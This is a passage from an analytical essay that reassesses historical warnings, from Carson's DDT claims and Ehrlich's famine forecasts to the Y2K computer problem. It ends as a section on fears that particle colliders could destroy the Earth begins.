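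The margin of error was wide, from just under twice the risk to 17 times. Tarone (2008), in *DDT and Breast Cancer*, objected that the fivefold figure appeared only after the researchers had adjusted for a second form of DDT, a minor contaminant of the commercial product. Cohn and colleagues replied that the body gets rid of the contaminant quickly, so it marks recent exposure. If so, adjusting for it helps to isolate the effect of DDT absorbed years earlier. Their argument is reasonable, but the fivefold figure depends on it.

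*DDT Exposure in Utero and Breast Cancer* (2015), by the same group, compared 118 of the Oakland mothers' daughters who had developed breast cancer by age 52 with 354 who had not. The odds of cancer were 3.7 times higher in the quarter whose mothers had carried the most of the contaminant than in the quarter whose mothers had carried the least. Among the mothers, however, higher levels of the contaminant had been associated with less cancer. Exposure in the womb may well have a different effect, but because the two results point in opposite directions, they need to be confirmed in another group of women.

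Taiwan offers a partial check. *Early-Life Exposure to DDT from Indoor Residual Spraying* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) followed about 2.5 million people born there between 1952 and 1958, when teams sprayed houses up to five times to control malaria. Each extra round of spraying was associated with about 4 or 5% more breast cancer and 16% more testicular cancer, although only 256 men had testicular cancer. The researchers knew how often each township was sprayed but not how much DDT each person absorbed, and they guessed people's birthplaces from later addresses. Before they adjusted for how urban each township was, breast cancer was most common in townships that were never sprayed.

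*Endocrine-disrupting chemicals and breast cancer* (2023) pools 24 studies and finds 22% higher odds of breast cancer in women with more exposure to DDT, with a margin of error from 3 to 45% and large disagreements between the studies. Carson wrote that a cause and its effect in the body may be far apart in time. In 2019 the Oakland group reported that breast cancer tended to appear about 40 years after a woman's first exposure, according to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *DDT Exposure Tied to Breast Cancer Risk for All Women*. A warning about harm that takes this long to appear is hard to refute, and more than sixty years after *Silent Spring*, whether DDT causes breast cancer is still an open question.

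### The attack and the ban

Chemical companies began attacking *Silent Spring* before it was published. Velsicol, which made two of the insecticides Carson criticised, threatened her publisher with legal action. Monsanto published a parody in which insects overrun an America without pesticides, and Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at American Cyanamid, said that following Carson would take humanity back to the Dark Ages. These replies mostly argued against giving up insecticides altogether, but Carson had written, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used."

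President Kennedy asked his science advisers to study pesticides. Their panel included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The Harvard Crimson reported that the members fully acknowledged the benefits of pesticides but sharply criticised the government's controls. They wanted an orderly reduction in the use of long-lasting pesticides, and eventually an end to the toxic ones. When Kennedy released the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Use of Pesticides* (1963) in May, he said he had already asked the responsible agencies to carry out its recommendations. Leading scientists had endorsed much of Carson's case within eight months of *Silent Spring*'s publication, while Patterson, who had better data of his own, waited much longer for such support.

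The ban took nine more years. After a long hearing, an examiner for the Environmental Protection Agency concluded in 1972 that DDT did not pose a cancer hazard to people and that its essential uses should continue. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him that June, citing both harm to wildlife and the risk of cancer. His order ended nearly all use on American crops from the end of the year, but still allowed DDT for public health emergencies and let manufacturers export it. American use had already been falling since 1959, three years before *Silent Spring*.

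### Did the restrictions cause millions of malaria deaths?

A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) says that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler. Many commentators have made the same charge in earnest, usually blaming Carson. The charge is true only if her book led to bans, the bans deprived poor countries of DDT, and malaria then killed millions of people whom DDT would have saved.

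DDT saved lives. Spraying teams coat the inside walls of houses with it, because mosquitoes rest there after biting. The malaria parasite needs about 12 days inside a mosquito before the insect can infect anyone, so killing mosquitoes within that time stops transmission even if some mosquitoes remain. In the 1950s, the World Health Organization (WHO) based its campaign to eradicate malaria on this method, and several regions eliminated the disease.

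WHO abandoned its campaign to eradicate malaria in 1969, three years before the American ban on DDT. One reason was that mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, which researchers had been reporting since 1951. Money and political interest were also running out, and the campaign had never covered most of tropical Africa, where most malaria deaths occur. People who blame Carson for malaria deaths often cite Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon. It recorded only 17 cases in 1963, stopped routine spraying because the disease seemed beaten, and had a huge epidemic by the end of the decade. The government then went back to using DDT, and no ban prevented it from buying more.

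The bans of the 1970s mostly covered farming and may even have helped malaria control, because spraying crops exposes mosquitoes to DDT and breeds resistance. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants that came into force in 2004, explicitly lets countries use DDT against disease-carrying insects until they have suitable alternatives. When Bouwman and colleagues wrote, countries were still using more than 5,000 tonnes a year for that purpose, most of it in India.

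A better argument against the restrictions concerns pressure short of a ban. In 1996 South Africa replaced DDT in its malaria programme with pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticide. A mosquito resistant to pyrethroids, but not to DDT, moved back into the country, and recorded cases rose to about 64,000 in 2000. The government brought DDT back and cases fell. At the same time, negotiators for the Stockholm treaty were considering a worldwide ban, and malaria specialists had to campaign for the exemption. Some aid agencies had also been reluctant to pay for DDT. It was cheap and lasted 6 to 12 months on a wall, so losing it could mean less spraying.

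In 2006 WHO recommended DDT as one of 12 insecticides for indoor spraying, and its malaria director publicly urged African countries to spray more. Critics of the restrictions treated this as an admission of error. In 2011 WHO repeated that DDT was necessary because nothing else was both as effective and as practical, but it wanted to end DDT use eventually. By 2011, mosquito resistance to DDT was widespread in sub-Saharan Africa and India.

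Hostility to DDT probably caused deaths in some places. South Africa is the clearest case, with recorded deaths in the hundreds. The claim that this hostility caused millions of deaths assumes that poor countries would otherwise have paid for spraying on a huge scale for decades and that their mosquitoes would have stayed vulnerable to DDT, and nobody has shown either.

The people DDT protects are also among the most exposed to it. Bouwman and colleagues cite a study of a malarial area in South Africa, where mothers in sprayed villages were 33% more likely to have sons with defects of the genitals or urinary tract. Because the study does not prove that DDT was the cause, and malaria kills young children, a health ministry may sensibly keep spraying while it looks for something safer.

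### Why there is no single verdict

Any overall verdict on *Silent Spring* depends on how much weight each claim gets. Someone who judges it as a book about wildlife will call it vindicated, but someone who read it in 1962 out of fear of cancer will not. A single verdict would also hide that Carson had good field evidence for the wildlife claim and little human evidence for the cancer claim, a difference a careful reader could have noticed at the time.

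The malaria dispute doesn't belong in the score because it is about what governments and aid agencies did after the warning. They could have made the same mistakes even if the book had been entirely accurate.

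## The Population Bomb

DDT saved many lives in poor countries, and Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, thought the resulting population growth had helped to bring on a famine. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he described how Ceylon's death rate halved within a decade of the first spraying in 1946. He argued that medicine and insecticides had cut deaths across much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, but birth rates had not fallen to match. His wife Anne helped write the book, but only his name appeared on it.

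Ehrlich's warning was only partly about technology. Patterson and Carson said particular products were doing harm. Ehrlich blamed modern medicine for speeding up population growth, but his main claim was that no technology could produce food fast enough to keep up.

### What he predicted

Ehrlich wrote on the first page of *The Population Bomb* that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", whatever anyone did. His 1967 article in *New Scientist* had put the famines between 1970 and 1985, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). Later in the book he allowed more time, writing that if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "certainly by the early 1980's". He cited an estimate that 3.5 million people would starve in 1968, and called this a mere handful compared with the number he expected to starve a decade later.

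Ehrlich added three scenarios, which he described as possibilities, not predictions. Two end in nuclear war. In the most optimistic one, up to half a billion people starve, which he called a fifth of the world's population, though by his own figures it was about a seventh. He did not qualify the forecast on the first page in this way.

Paul Ehrlich's later forecasts were bolder. In 1969 he expected a starving Japan and China to invade Russia within a decade, according to *Food's Frontier*, a book about agricultural research. He also said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in the year 2000.

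### An outsider who agreed with the officials

Ehrlich had a doctorate in entomology and was an expert on butterflies. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, says Ehrlich's most important work was a 1964 paper with the botanist Peter Raven on how butterflies and plants shape each other's evolution. Ehrlich was a full professor at a leading university, but demography, agronomy and economics were outside his discipline.

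But Ehrlich was hardly an outsider in his opinions. He took his title from a pamphlet that the Hugh Moore Fund, a private foundation, had been distributing since 1954, in more than two million copies. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations had been paying for birth control research since the 1950s. *World Population Problems*, published by the US National Academies, made his basic point that the birth rate had to fall or the death rate would rise. India had run an official birth control programme since 1951. Six US agencies spent $33 million on family planning in 1967, and the World Bank began lending for it in 1970.

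Ehrlich differed from the officials mainly in being more certain and supporting stronger measures. He objected that family planning let couples have as many children as they wanted, which he thought was too many. He called for taxes on children in the United States, and for "compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Many experts did not share his certainty about famine. He reported that some agricultural specialists, especially in the US government, had become cautiously optimistic after the good harvests of 1967, but he thought favorable weather had misled them. His book was therefore an early warning of mass famine, but not of rapid population growth, which officials already worried about.

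Ehrlich had done better when he warned about something in his own field. In 1957 the US Department of Agriculture began spraying two powerful insecticides to wipe out the fire ant, a stinging pest that infested about 20 million acres of the South. Ehrlich wrote to the agriculture secretary that the ant would be one of the last insects to disappear, because such a large population probably included some resistant individuals. After nearly four years and perhaps $15 million, the ant was still turning up in new counties, and the spraying seemed to have killed a lot of wildlife. This account comes from Ehrlich and reflects well on him, but he takes the results from William Brown, an ant specialist at Cornell University.

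### The argument

A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year doubles at regular intervals. The doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 ÷ r ≈ 70 ÷ (annual growth in percent)

A population growing 2% a year doubles in 35 years rather than 50, because the added people have children too. Ehrlich put the world's doubling time at 37 years and that of most poor countries at 20 to 35. A poor country whose population doubles in 25 years must also double its food, roads and doctors in that time to keep living standards from falling.

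Ehrlich imagined the world's population doubling every 37 years for another 900 years, which would leave about 100 people on each square yard of the planet. He called the assumption absurd and used it to show that growth must stop at some point. But the calculation doesn't show when growth will stop, or whether it will stop through fewer births or more deaths.

To predict famine in the 1970s, Ehrlich also had to show that harvests could not keep up with a population growing by 2 or 3% a year. His evidence was that food production per person in poor countries had been falling since about 1958. In 1966 the world gained 70 million people but grew no more food than the year before, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India.

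Ehrlich rejected nearly all the proposed remedies. Cleared rainforest soil could harden into a kind of rock. Even on the most optimistic forecasts, all the world's desalination plants would supply only a thirtieth of the water the United States would need in 1984. Nobody knew how to farm the sea's microscopic plants. A cheap protein mixture made from corn and cottonseed had won few customers in Central America after more than a decade.

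He was right that none of these would feed the world in the 1970s. But his forecast required every remedy to fail, and new high-yield wheat, rice and corn worked. He wrote that they had more potential than any other current programme and could at least double harvests under good conditions. Farmers had already planted about 16 million acres of them in the 1967–68 season. But many farmers lacked irrigation or credit for fertiliser, and nobody knew how well the plants would resist pests. These doubts were reasonable, and he concluded from them that it would be wise to plan on the more pessimistic estimates.

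### Why the famines did not come

Traditional wheat is tall, and with a lot of fertiliser its heads grow so heavy that the stalks fall over. Norman Borlaug and his colleagues in Mexico bred a short, stiff-stemmed wheat that could stay upright and turn the extra fertiliser into grain. India doubled its wheat harvest between 1965 and 1973, according to the Earth Policy Institute. That is about 9% a year, three times the fastest population growth that Ehrlich reported for India. India's total grain harvest also rose. Ehrlich had quoted an expert who thought it had reached its maximum for the next few years at about 95 million tons, but by 1970–71 it was about 108 million.

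People also began having fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1968, the year the book came out, and is now below 1%. The average number of births per woman has fallen from about five to a little over two. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation*, Ehrlich credited education and jobs for women, better access to contraception and the rising cost of large families.

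He had described a similar change in 1968, when he explained why the populations of industrial countries grew slowly. Parents there no longer needed children to work on the farm or support them in old age, and children had become expensive. He did not expect this to happen in poor countries in time. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* contrasts natural scientists, who extended trends into the future, with social scientists, who were more cautious because people change their behaviour when their incentives change. It adds that Ehrlich dismissed all but political incentives, which is slightly unfair, since he wanted to tax large families and reward childless ones. But he thought governments would have to push people into having smaller families, and underestimated how many would choose to without being pushed.

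Trade also helped. American grain exports more than doubled during the 1970s, and countries such as South Korea paid for imported food by selling manufactured goods. Ehrlich had thought that American surpluses were gone and that the other exporters would sell only to countries that could pay. The grain market did come under strain between 1972 and 1974, when harvests failed in several regions, the Soviet Union bought huge amounts of grain and the price of wheat roughly tripled.

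Some people did starve. The worst famines of the 1970s were in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and the countries along the southern edge of the Sahara, and even the higher estimates add up to a few million deaths. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in the years just before and after. Floods had put farm labourers out of work, and they could not afford rice. In the 1980s the deadliest famine was in Ethiopia, where between 400,000 and a million people died. Estimates of famine deaths in North Korea in the 1990s range from a few hundred thousand to about three million, and about 250,000 people died in Somalia between 2010 and 2012. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions, but it came before Ehrlich's book and resulted mainly from government policy.

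| Forecast in 1968 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | A few million died in famines |
| The world's death rate rises substantially | It fell from 13 per thousand people in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90 |
| India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 | It gained nearly that many and stopped depending on food aid |
| The United States needs 600 billion gallons of water a day by 1984 and is "dying of thirst" | Water use peaked around 1980, at well under 500 billion |

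The death rates come from the encyclopedia article *The Population Bomb*, which also reports that the population has more than doubled and that people now consume 24% more calories each. In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since the book came out. That figure covers four decades and includes people who died of disease after hunger had weakened them. In 1968 Ehrlich had counted such deaths as part of the existing toll and predicted much worse famines on top of it. If those famines had come, the world's death rate would have risen.

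### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought that shortages raise prices, which leads people to find new supplies, substitutes and better methods. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to a bet in *Social Science Quarterly*. Ehrlich could choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and Simon would bet that their prices, adjusted for inflation, would not rise. Simon proposed a stake of $10,000, but they settled on $1,000.

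Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, put $200 on each, and set the bet to run from September 1980 to September 1990. The loser would pay the change in the value of the basket. The price of copper, for instance, fell by about 24%, so Ehrlich owed $48 on that $200. All five metals became cheaper, and in October 1990 he sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to Human Progress.

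Simon was partly lucky. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) applied the bet to each metal in every decade since 1900 and found that each man would have won about half the time. Nickel and chromium cost more in 1989 than in 1980, so Ehrlich would have won on those two if the bet had ended a year earlier. In 1990 Simon offered a second bet, for any future date, and Ehrlich would have won it in 2011, when all five metals had risen in price. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* found that by 2024 only copper and chromium cost more than in 1980.

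Ten years was too short to test either man's view, since recessions and wars can move metal prices more than scarcity does. The longer record favours Simon. The world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as in 1900, and by Our World in Data's figures the prices of the five metals have hardly changed overall. But Simon's victory is not evidence about famine, because the bet covered only metals. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet on 15 environmental trends, including global temperature. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare.

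### Forced sterilisation in India

In 1967 an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed compulsory sterilisation for every man with three or more children. Ehrlich supported the idea and wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help (Demsas 2026, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*).

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in India in June 1975, and her son Sanjay led a sterilisation drive. Officials with quotas to fill withheld salaries, licences and food rations from people who refused, and police rounded up men in some villages. Doctors sterilised more than eight million people in the year to March 1977. An official inquiry later counted 1,774 deaths after the operations and hundreds of complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised. Voters voted Gandhi out in 1977, partly in anger at the campaign. Indian men have largely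 avoided vasectomies since, so nearly all the people sterilised there are women.

Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged the Indian campaign and China's one-child policy, and that Ehrlich never expressed regret. Chandrasekhar made his proposal before the book came out, so India's officials did not get the idea from Ehrlich. Foreign governments and lenders had more influence. During the droughts of the mid-1960s, President Lyndon Johnson released food aid to India a little at a time, partly to press its government to do more on farming and birth control. The World Bank was lending to India's population programme by 1972, and its president, Robert McNamara, praised the government's resolve when he visited during the drive in 1976. Ehrlich's influence on China is harder to show. Song Jian, the missile scientist whose projections helped persuade China's leaders, had learned his method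 from European engineers.

Ehrlich's share of the blame is therefore limited, but he made compulsion look reasonable to millions of readers. The Conversation reports that the book sold more than two million copies and that he appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. Someone who believes that hundreds of millions will otherwise starve can justify almost anything. In Ehrlich's most hopeful scenario, the United States cuts off food to India in 1974 because it considers the country beyond help. India was in fact close to feeding itself at the time. By contrast, people who responded to the same fear by planting better wheat did some good whether or not a famine was coming.

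### The case for Ehrlich

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, and his obituaries were divided. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, stressed his belief that scientists have a duty to speak out. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, pointed out that Singapore, China, South Korea and other countries now worry about too few births. A tribute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that called him a visionary provoked Demsas.

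Ehrlich's defenders sometimes argue that warnings from him and others prevented the famines. A warning that people heed can look mistaken, but the dates don't fit here. In November 1965, Lester Brown, a US agricultural official whom Ehrlich quotes in the book, drafted a plan to raise India's harvests. Farmers had planted millions of acres of the new grains before the book came out in May 1968. Fear of famine did drive some of this work, but that fear came from agricultural insiders after India's harvest failed in 1965. Ehrlich has a better claim to have helped on birth control. Dorling credits him with encouraging access to contraception and abortion around the world, though fertility was already falling in several countries, including Taiwan and South Korea.

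The other defence is that the limits Ehrlich warned about are real, but he got the date wrong. In 2009 the Ehrlichs wrote that the book's most serious flaw may have been too much optimism about the future. But nobody can check a warning about limits that gives no date, so the fact that it hasn't been disproved doesn't count in its favour. The book's warnings about lead from petrol, pesticides in birds of prey and the buildup of carbon dioxide held up better, but Ehrlich had taken these from other scientists.

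Ehrlich argued that population lay behind nearly all environmental damage. In 1971 he and John Holdren wrote this as

I = P × A × T

where I is the impact on the environment, P is population, A is consumption per person, and T is the damage done by each unit of consumption. Dorling objects that A is just total consumption C divided by P, so the population cancels out and leaves I = C × T. The algebra is correct, but it does not show that population is irrelevant, since a country that doubles its population at the same standard of living doubles C. The formula's real weakness is that it cannot tell anyone which factor is changing most. The historian Naomi Oreskes, in Prickly Paradigm Press' *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population*, argues that for climate change the main driver is the burning of fossil fuels, and that population growth is not even the major one.

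In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then fall, because families are getting smaller. Ehrlich called ending population growth through fewer births the "birth rate solution". In most countries this is happening without the compulsion he thought it might need.

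## The year 2000 computer problem

Ehrlich's defenders say that warnings prevented the famines, though the dates do not fit. Programmers say that their warnings about the year 2000 also prevented a disaster, and they have a better case. For decades most business software had stored years as two digits, so 65 meant 1965. Programmers feared that on 1 January 2000 computers worldwide would read 00 as 1900. The fault became known as Y2K or the millennium bug, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. When the date arrived very little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

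### Two digits

Early computers read their data from punched cards with 80 columns, so leaving the "19" out of a year freed two columns. It also saved disk space, which cost about $175 a month per megabyte to lease in 1963, compared with less than 10 cents by the late 1990s, according to Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999). The magazine estimates that dropping the century saved about 1% of all data space.

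Most programmers also expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000. In the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017), the engineer who led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, quotes Alan Greenspan. Greenspan wrote such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and later ran the US central bank. He reportedly told Congress that it "never entered our minds" that they would last more than a few years. But companies kept old programs that worked, and computer makers made sure new machines could run them.

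Suppose a customer deposits $1,000 in 1995 at 5% simple interest and closes the account in 2000. The bank's program finds the number of years by subtraction.

- With four digits: 2000 − 1995 = 5 years, and the interest is 1,000 × 0.05 × 5 = $250.
- With two digits: 00 − 95 = −95 years, and the interest is 1,000 × 0.05 × (−95) = −$4,750.

The bank would charge the customer $4,750, or pay out that much if the program ignored minus signs. Two-digit years also caused mistakes about people's ages. According to Peter Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks*, a kindergarten in Minnesota invited Mary Bandar, who was 104, to enroll in 1992 because her birth year was recorded as '88.

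The obvious repair was to add the missing digits to every date. But a bank might have more than 50,000 programs that passed dates to one another, so changing one meant changing others. Many programmers chose a cheaper repair called windowing, which kept the two digits and had the program read 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the problem until the end of the window.

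### The programmers who warned

*Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers* (Doran and Lott, 2018) credits the first public warning to Bob Bemer, who had helped to develop COBOL, the main programming language for business. That warning, in *What's the Date?* (Honeywell Computer Journal, 1971), was very mild. The article is mostly about whether to write the day, month or year first. A note near the end says that "extreme caution should be exercised" when shortening the year, but does not mention 2000. Bemer published a more widely read warning in the magazine *Interface Age* in 1979. *Y2K* (Taylor, 1999), an article in *Time*, says that people ridiculed it.

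In January 1985 several other programmers discussed the fault online, in an exchange titled *Computer bugs in the year 2000*. One pointed out that some companies were running programs after losing the source code, the text a programmer needs to change them.

Peter de Jager, a Canadian, noticed the problem in the late 1970s as a young computer operator at IBM. He told Columbia Engineering that when he raised it, his boss replied, "Relax, somebody will fix it by then." In 1993 the trade magazine *Computerworld* published his article "Doomsday 2000", which got the industry's attention. Despite the title, he mainly predicted that the fault would cost billions of dollars to repair and that the industry would lose the public's trust.

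De Jager's later writing was more alarming. In *You've got to be Kidding!* (1997), he wrote that "unless they are fixed", all the world's computer programs would stop on 1 January 2000, leaving no air traffic and no traffic lights. This was an exaggeration even with that condition, since many programs never use the date, but he took the condition seriously. By mid-1999 he thought the repairs had gone well, and when a newspaper asked to photograph his survival supplies, he said he had none. He spent New Year's Eve on a flight to London.

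Bemer and de Jager were both insiders in their field and had worked for computer manufacturers. Both eventually had a financial stake in the warning. Bemer founded a company in 1997 to sell a repair, and de Jager made his living from lectures and advice on the problem. But each had first given the warning many years earlier, when he had nothing to gain.

Most predictions of social collapse came from other people. Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, expected the fault to destroy modern society. In a *Time* poll in January 1999, 9% of people thought the world as we know it was likely to end, and a third said they might stockpile food and water. These fears depended heavily on embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pipelines and power stations. Programmers could rewrite office software, but replacing the chips would have meant scrapping much of the equipment that contained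 them.

### What the repairs cost

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collects most of the estimates below. There was no agreed method for making them.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
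| International Data Corporation (IDC), a research firm | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group, a consultancy | United States | $150 to 225 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

De Jager himself estimated the worldwide cost at $300 to 400 billion. The Commerce Department noted that some of the money paid for new equipment that companies would have bought later anyway, so the totals overstate the cost of the fault.

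### Why a quiet New Year proves little

The senators concluded that the spending had been necessary. Stephen Horn, who led a parallel inquiry in the House of Representatives, pointed to private companies as independent proof. He said their boards would never have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000).

The Australian economist Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, thinks most of the money was wasted, and explains why sensible boards would have spent it anyway. A manager who suggested waiting to repair programs until they failed would gain little by being right, but would be blamed and perhaps sued if anything broke. A manager who suggested checking everything took no such risk, because people would credit the checks if nothing happened. Horn's argument therefore shows that boards were afraid of the fault,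 but not that it was dangerous.

The quiet New Year could not settle the argument either, because of the preparedness paradox, also called the prevention paradox. The invented figures below illustrate how much a calm January should count as evidence that the fault was harmless. The likelihood ratio is the second column divided by the third.

| Country | Chance of calm if harmless | Chance of calm if dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
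|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired everything | 100% | 95% | About 1 |
| Repaired nothing | 100% | 10% | 10 |
| Repaired little, but foreign suppliers had fixed much of its software | 100% | 50% | 2 |

A lack of computer trouble in a country that made no repairs is strong evidence that the fault was harmless, but it is almost no evidence if the country repaired everything. Quiggin therefore looked for places that had prepared little. His critics reply that those places had more protection than he thinks.

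### Italy and the other late starters

Italy was Quiggin's main example. Its official committee on the problem first met in February 1999, and the committee's head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November a British advisory body told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Italy then had only minor trouble. Court computers failed in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari accidentally erased its 1999 data, and the main telephone company had billing faults. Quiggin rejected the explanation that Italy had too few computers to be at risk, because it had plenty and countries that relied on old machines should have suffered most.

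The Senate committee admitted it was surprised by how few problems occurred abroad. It suggested that foreign countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, and that multinational companies had repaired their overseas branches and pressed the host countries to prepare. Some organisations had switched to manual operation for the night or kept extra staff on duty. Others had turned their computers' clocks back, which hid the fault without fixing it.

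Thomas adds that suppliers had corrected software used around the world. Automated tools also eventually cut the cost of repairing a line of code to a few cents, from the $1 or $2 that companies expected to pay in 1996. Countries that started late could use tools that the early starters had paid for.

The spending figures support both sides to some extent. Thomas quotes a body set up under the United Nations, which calculated that Italy spent about $97 per telephone line on the problem in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. So Italy had not ignored the problem. But Americans had been paying for repairs for several years, and IDC's total of $134 billion comes to about $780 for each of the 172 million American telephone lines. If Italy did most of its spending in 1999, it spent roughly an eighth as much per line as the United States and still came through safely.

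Quiggin asks why Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, did not wait as Italy did. The question is fair for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to pay for the tools. He also points out that shared repairs could not have protected embedded chips if, as the warnings claimed, people had to check them one by one. The engineers' reply is therefore much stronger for software than for chips.

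### Small firms and quiet repairs

Small firms are in some ways a better comparison, because they operated in the same countries as the big companies that had prepared. The United States had more than 23 million small businesses, and surveys suggested many were not ready, but few reported trouble in January. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, argued that firms do not report faults they fix quickly. In surveys before the New Year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had date failures, and the public had heard of almost none of these failures.

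Quiggin says this reply supports his point, because firms that could repair these faults before anyone noticed could have waited for the faults to appear. He is probably right about a small firm's accounts, but a quick repair often depended on work that a supplier had already done. In January 2000 some American shops charged customers twice because they had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software. They could fix this quickly because the upgrade already existed.

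The Senate committee's list of failures also includes surveys that found computer failures at about 5% of British private firms and malfunctions at more than 15% of small French businesses. Britain had prepared more, so this is the difference one would expect if preparation helped, but the surveys may have counted different things. The committee also noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

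Waiting to fix a system until it fails works only if someone notices the failure. From January 2000, a computer system used by nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages, which affect the estimated risk of Down's syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some who should have had further tests were told they did not need them. The mistake came to light only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Repairs could also go wrong, and a faulty one left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

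### Evidence from before the date

The best evidence comes from tests in which people set the clocks of unrepaired computers forward, because the results do not depend on what happened in January 2000. In 1997 Chrysler tried this at a car plant in Michigan. The security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks used for payroll stopped working. A Swedish nuclear utility did the same in 1998, and its computers shut down the reactor. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

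Tests also showed that fears about embedded chips were exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 or 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing suggested that only 0.001% would, at least two thousand times fewer. Quiggin had argued that engineers were unlikely to make a device depend on knowing the date, since it would then fail whenever someone changed the battery.

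Quiggin also thinks that the calm of 1999 should have reassured people. Many programs were already handling dates in 2000, and Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many the next year. Since no critical system had failed, his best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because large organisations had done much of their repair work by then. But Thomas drew a similar conclusion at the time. He told Columbia Engineering that he was fairly confident because failures had not multiplied as the date approached, though he filled his baths with water just in case.

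The two sides now agree on more than you would think from their slogans. In the comments on *Y2K*, a blog post he wrote 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that the repairs were a success for big organisations whose essential systems needed correct dates. He objects to what happened elsewhere, including advice to check whether microwave ovens were ready. So the programmers' basic warning was right, and the repairs very probably prevented serious trouble in large systems such as payrolls and bank accounts, but the warnings that society would collapse were a false alarm. It is still unclear how much of the money was wasted, partly because hardly anyone investigated. Australia's official report on its programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

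The evidence that the ozone treaty averted harm is stronger, although no one can observe what would have happened if CFC production had continued. Scientists watched the damage grow before governments acted and then level off as chlorine fell. The year 2000 fault had one main date, so scientists had no similar trend to track.

### The next date

Many older systems count time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and store the count in 32 binary digits, one of which shows whether the number is negative. The largest count they can hold is

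2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647 seconds, or about 68 years

The count will run out on 19 January 2038, and unrepaired systems will jump back to December 1901. A 64-digit count would last about 290 billion years, and an embedded-systems programmer who commented on Quiggin's post was already making such changes. The Senate committee did not expect widespread trouble in 2038, because the limit affects only particular systems, whereas the year 2000 problem came from a habit shared by nearly all programmers, and because the year 2000 had made people aware of such dates.

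The 2038 problem could provide a better test of the two readings than 2000 did. Engineers could set clocks forward on a random sample of unrepaired systems, publish what share fail and how badly, and record which systems their owners later repair. If the systems left unrepaired cause little trouble in 2038, Quiggin's advice to wait would look right for systems of that kind.

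## Fears that particle colliders could destroy the Earth

Nobody can safely test whether a machine will destroy the Earth, whereas engineers could test a computer for the year 2000 fault by setting its clock forward. Walter Wagner raised this problem in a letter that *Scientific American* printed in July 1999, after the magazine had described a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. He asked whether the collider might create a tiny black hole that would sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet within minutes. By his own calculations the machine was too weak for this, but he added that his calculations "might be wrong", and that the only way to find the threshold was to build a collider and run it.

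Physicists designed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The collisions briefly recreate the hot, dense matter that filled the universe just after the Big Bang.

### From a letter to a formal review

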